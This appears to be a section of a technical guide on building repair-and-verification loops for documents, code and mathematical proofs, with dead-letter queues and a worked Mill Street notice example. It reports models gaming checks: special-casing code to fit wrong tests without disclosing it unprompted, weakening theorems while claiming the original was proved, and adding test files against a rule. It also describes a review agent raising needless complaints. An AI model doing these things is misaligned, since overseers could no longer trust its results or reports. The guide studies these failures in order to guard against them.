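The pipeline should rank versions by hard requirements first and use preferences only to break ties. With a single weighted score, several satisfied preferences could outweigh a failed hard requirement, such as a missing street name. The person who sets the requirements should also classify them as hard requirements or preferences before the run. Otherwise, the repairer could pass the check by treating a difficult requirement as optional.

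Any version released with violations should come with a list of them, and the pipeline shouldn't rely on the repairer to provide that list unprompted. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave models programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 by adding special cases to its code to fit a wrong test. When asked for a final report, Claude models disclosed the special case in all 55 such runs. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. In a separate trial, a small model was told to say so if the tests could not all pass, and it reported failure in all 12 runs. Asking for a report takes little effort, but a list taken directly from the checker's results is safer.

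If no version is good enough, the pipeline can release nothing. Suppose a right output is worth $10, a wrong one does $90 of damage, and the best version has a probability p of being right. Releasing it is worth, on average,

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

dollars, so it beats releasing nothing only if p is above 0.9. If a person can reliably correct the output for $5, that option is worth $5, and release without review is better only if p is above 0.95. At $15, the review would cost more than the output is worth.

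Abstaining from uncertain cases can make a pipeline's remaining decisions more reliable. *VeriCUA* (2026) checks whether agents have completed tasks on a computer or phone, and abstains when its evidence is inconclusive or its checks disagree. On Android tasks it decided 82% of cases and got 95.1% of those right, compared with 90.5% overall. On scientific software it decided only 70% and got 91.6% of those right, compared with 86.4% overall. Someone still has to deal with the undecided cases, which could mean reviewing almost a third of the work.

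### Asking a person

When information is missing, asking one question can replace many rounds of repair. The repairer of the original Mill Street notice made up the detail that people could collect water at the town hall. If the notice had to name a place, the pipeline should have asked the office for it. Waiting for the answer takes time, but another model wouldn't have known the place either.

People's attention is limited, so a pipeline should also limit how many questions it asks them. Except on the probability problems, An and colleagues asked an expert to assess at most one proof per problem and did not send revised proofs after a rejection.

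*Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, a programmer's account of reviewing code changes with agents, shows how agents can call for help unnecessarily. For security reasons, the reviewing agent could see only the changed lines, so it raised every concern it couldn't rule out. The agent doing the work either tried to satisfy mistaken complaints or gave up, and the programmer had to step in.

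The programmer then told the working agent how little the reviewer could see and let it dismiss, fix or escalate each complaint separately. To dismiss a complaint, the agent had to check the code and explain what it found. The loop became more likely to end in approval, though the account includes no success rates and approval doesn't prove that the code was right.

### Setting an item aside

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. A message queue holds jobs, called messages, until a program can process them. If the program fails on a message, the queue normally delivers it again. *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS*, from Amazon's cloud computing documentation, uses the term "poison pill" for a message that a program can receive but never process. A dead-letter queue stores such messages separately so that someone can examine them.

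Microsoft's *Overview of Service Bus dead-letter queues* describes a system that, by default, attempts delivery ten times before moving a message to the dead-letter queue. The system records the reason and a description of the error with the message. An application can also reject a bad message immediately. The dead-letter queue has no automatic cleanup, so messages stay until someone removes them. An operator can correct the problem and resubmit the message.

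Amazon SQS lets users set how many times a message can be attempted before it moves to a dead-letter queue. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* warns that with a limit of one, a single failure would move the message. It also points users to alarms for new arrivals, which matter because messages in the dead-letter queue can expire. If that queue keeps messages for four days, a message that spent one day in a standard queue before moving there has only three days left. Once someone has fixed the cause, a redrive returns messages to their original queue by default, according to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*.

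Much of this also applies to text and code. A pipeline can set aside a document that keeps failing, record the reason, alert someone and continue with other documents. It can return the document to the loop after someone corrects the checker or supplies the missing information. Returning it unchanged to the same loop would probably repeat the failure.

Each repair can damage a document, whereas a message can go through ten delivery attempts unchanged. The pipeline therefore has to store the original and every later version, and may need a lower cap on attempts. A dead-letter queue also catches only reported failures, so a wrong document that the checker accepts will never reach it.

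AWS advises against dead-letter queues for instructions that must stay in sequence, such as a list of video edits, because removing one changes the meaning of the next. Similarly, if code changes build on each other and the third fails, the pipeline should hold the fourth too.

### Limits on both acceptance and rejection

The olympiad system in Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, has one counter for accepting a proof and another for giving up on it. It works like this:

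1. A model writes a solution.
2. The model reviews and improves it. This gives it more room to think, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used its full allowance of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as verifier. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
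4. An optional review deletes mistaken complaints from the list.
5. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.

Huang and Yang's loop accepts a solution after five passes in a row and rejects it after ten steps with major problems. They ran the procedure several times from new drafts, so a rejection didn't end work on the problem.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, scoring about 85.7% with each model. Choosing the best of 32 single answers had scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The system was run repeatedly, so its score isn't the chance that one run succeeds. In a separate evaluation on a contest for university students, the system scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

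Moshkov and colleagues' newer system is stricter about acceptance. Two of its model versions each grade a proof eight times, and all 16 scores must be full marks. If no proof passes, the system revises the highest-ranked ones, for up to eight rounds in total. If there is still no passing proof, it uses the best one it has.

In a test on 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong ones and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. A loop that threw rejected proofs away would therefore discard most of the correct ones. Here, false rejections mostly cause delay, because a rejected proof keeps its rank and can still be the final submission. Requiring only 14 of 16 favorable judgments would have reduced false rejections to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%.

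Even unanimous acceptance did not guarantee that a proof was correct. Of the 25 proofs the system accepted, a jury of other models gave 23 full marks, one 6 out of 7 and one zero. A counterexample refuted the proof that scored zero, even though it had passed all 16 judgments and eight more from the third version.

The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 contest, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Four proofs received full marks, and the other two received one point each. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the procedure would be worth using on few documents.

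QED's verifier was also selective, accepting 17 of 214 proofs in one configuration. Experts agreed with all 17, but with so few accepted, the true share of wrong proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%. The system solved 5 of 18 research projects, at roughly $50 to $1,000 each.

### Passing by changing the check

A repairer that can edit the requirements or the tests can easily pass by changing them. An and colleagues found that models writing proofs sometimes added a stronger assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. Such a proof could be valid without proving that theorem. QED now compares the original problem word by word with the claim that the proof establishes, and automatically fails the proof if it finds any discrepancy.

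The pipeline can also prevent the repairer from changing the requirement. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, the verifier takes only the proof from the model and attaches it to the original theorem, so the model can't weaken what it has to prove.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses "test-oracle tampering" to mean changing whatever determines whether code is correct, including tests, expected outputs and instructions to skip a test. In one of its cases, an agent working on Django, a web framework, acknowledged a rule against modifying tests and then created a new file in the test folder. Adding a test is less serious than editing an existing one, but it still broke the rule. Read-only access to the test folder would have prevented this, and the pipeline should run its final check with a clean copy of the tests.

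Protecting the tests doesn't stop a model from fitting its code to a wrong test, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiment. If a test is wrong, a person should correct it in a separate step and then run the corrected test on every saved version.

### One document from start to finish

In another invented run, the water company asks the town office to add a safety sentence to its notice: "Run cold taps for five minutes once the supply returns." The notice must still contain "Mill Street", "9 a.m." and "bottled water". The office marks those three phrases and the safety sentence as hard requirements and the 15-word limit as a preference.

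| Round | Version | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No water on Mill Street from 9 a.m. Monday. Run cold taps for five minutes once the supply returns. | 19 words, four too many; "bottled water" missing |
| 1 | No water on Mill Street from 9 a.m. Monday; the town will provide bottled water. | Safety sentence missing |
| 2 | No water on Mill Street from 9 a.m. Monday; the town will provide bottled water. Run cold taps for five minutes once the supply returns. | 25 words, ten too many |
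| 3 | Same as round 1 | Safety sentence missing |

Round 1 fixes both violations but creates a third. Round 2 fixes that one and brings back the first. In round 3, the new version has the same fingerprint as the round 1 version, so the loop stops.

The pipeline now looks for the cause. In its records, no version has passed both the word limit and the safety sentence checks. A repeated version doesn't prove that the requirements conflict when a language model does the repairs, but here a word count does. The three phrases take six words and the safety sentence takes ten, so a valid notice needs at least 16. Because that exceeds the limit, trying another model or starting over would waste money.

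The pipeline then restores the version from round 2, the only one that meets every hard requirement. Returning the last version would have dropped the safety sentence. The pipeline sends the restored version to the office with a question about whether to allow a longer notice or put the safety sentence somewhere else. If nobody answers in time, it can release this version with a note that it is ten words over. If the word limit were a hard requirement, the pipeline could not release any version.

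The office decides to send the safety sentence separately, when the water comes back on. The pipeline records the new requirements and rechecks every saved version. The version from round 1 has exactly 15 words and now passes, so the notice needs no further repair.

### What to log

That recovery was possible only because the pipeline had kept a version it once rejected. A useful log contains:

- the requirements, and which versions of the checker, model and prompt the loop used;
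- every version of the document, with its fingerprint and the version it came from;
- the result of every check on every version (pass, fail or no result), and the exact report that the repairer received;
- whether each repair fixed the violation it was meant to fix;
- the reason for stopping and the suspected cause of the failure;
- the version returned, its remaining violations and any decision by a person.

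Some current systems already do part of this. *Sentry* (2026), which helps agents recover from failures, separately judges whether an intervention fixed the original problem and whether the whole task succeeded. *Bolzano* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps notes on failed approaches for later rounds and treats its proofs as candidates until a person or a formal system has checked them.

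A pipeline should record specifically why it stopped. *VeruSteer* (2026), which repairs programs until a verifier can prove them correct, stops when the proof succeeds, when the verifier's report contains no error it can classify, or when the rounds run out. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) sends an agent back at most three times if it tries to finish without an approved result, and reruns attempts that a service failure has spoiled. If the log recorded every unsuccessful run only as "failed", readers could not tell which runs needed a better repairer and which only needed a rerun. For the Mill Street notice, the entry should be "round 3 repeats round 1; safety sentence and word limit conflict".
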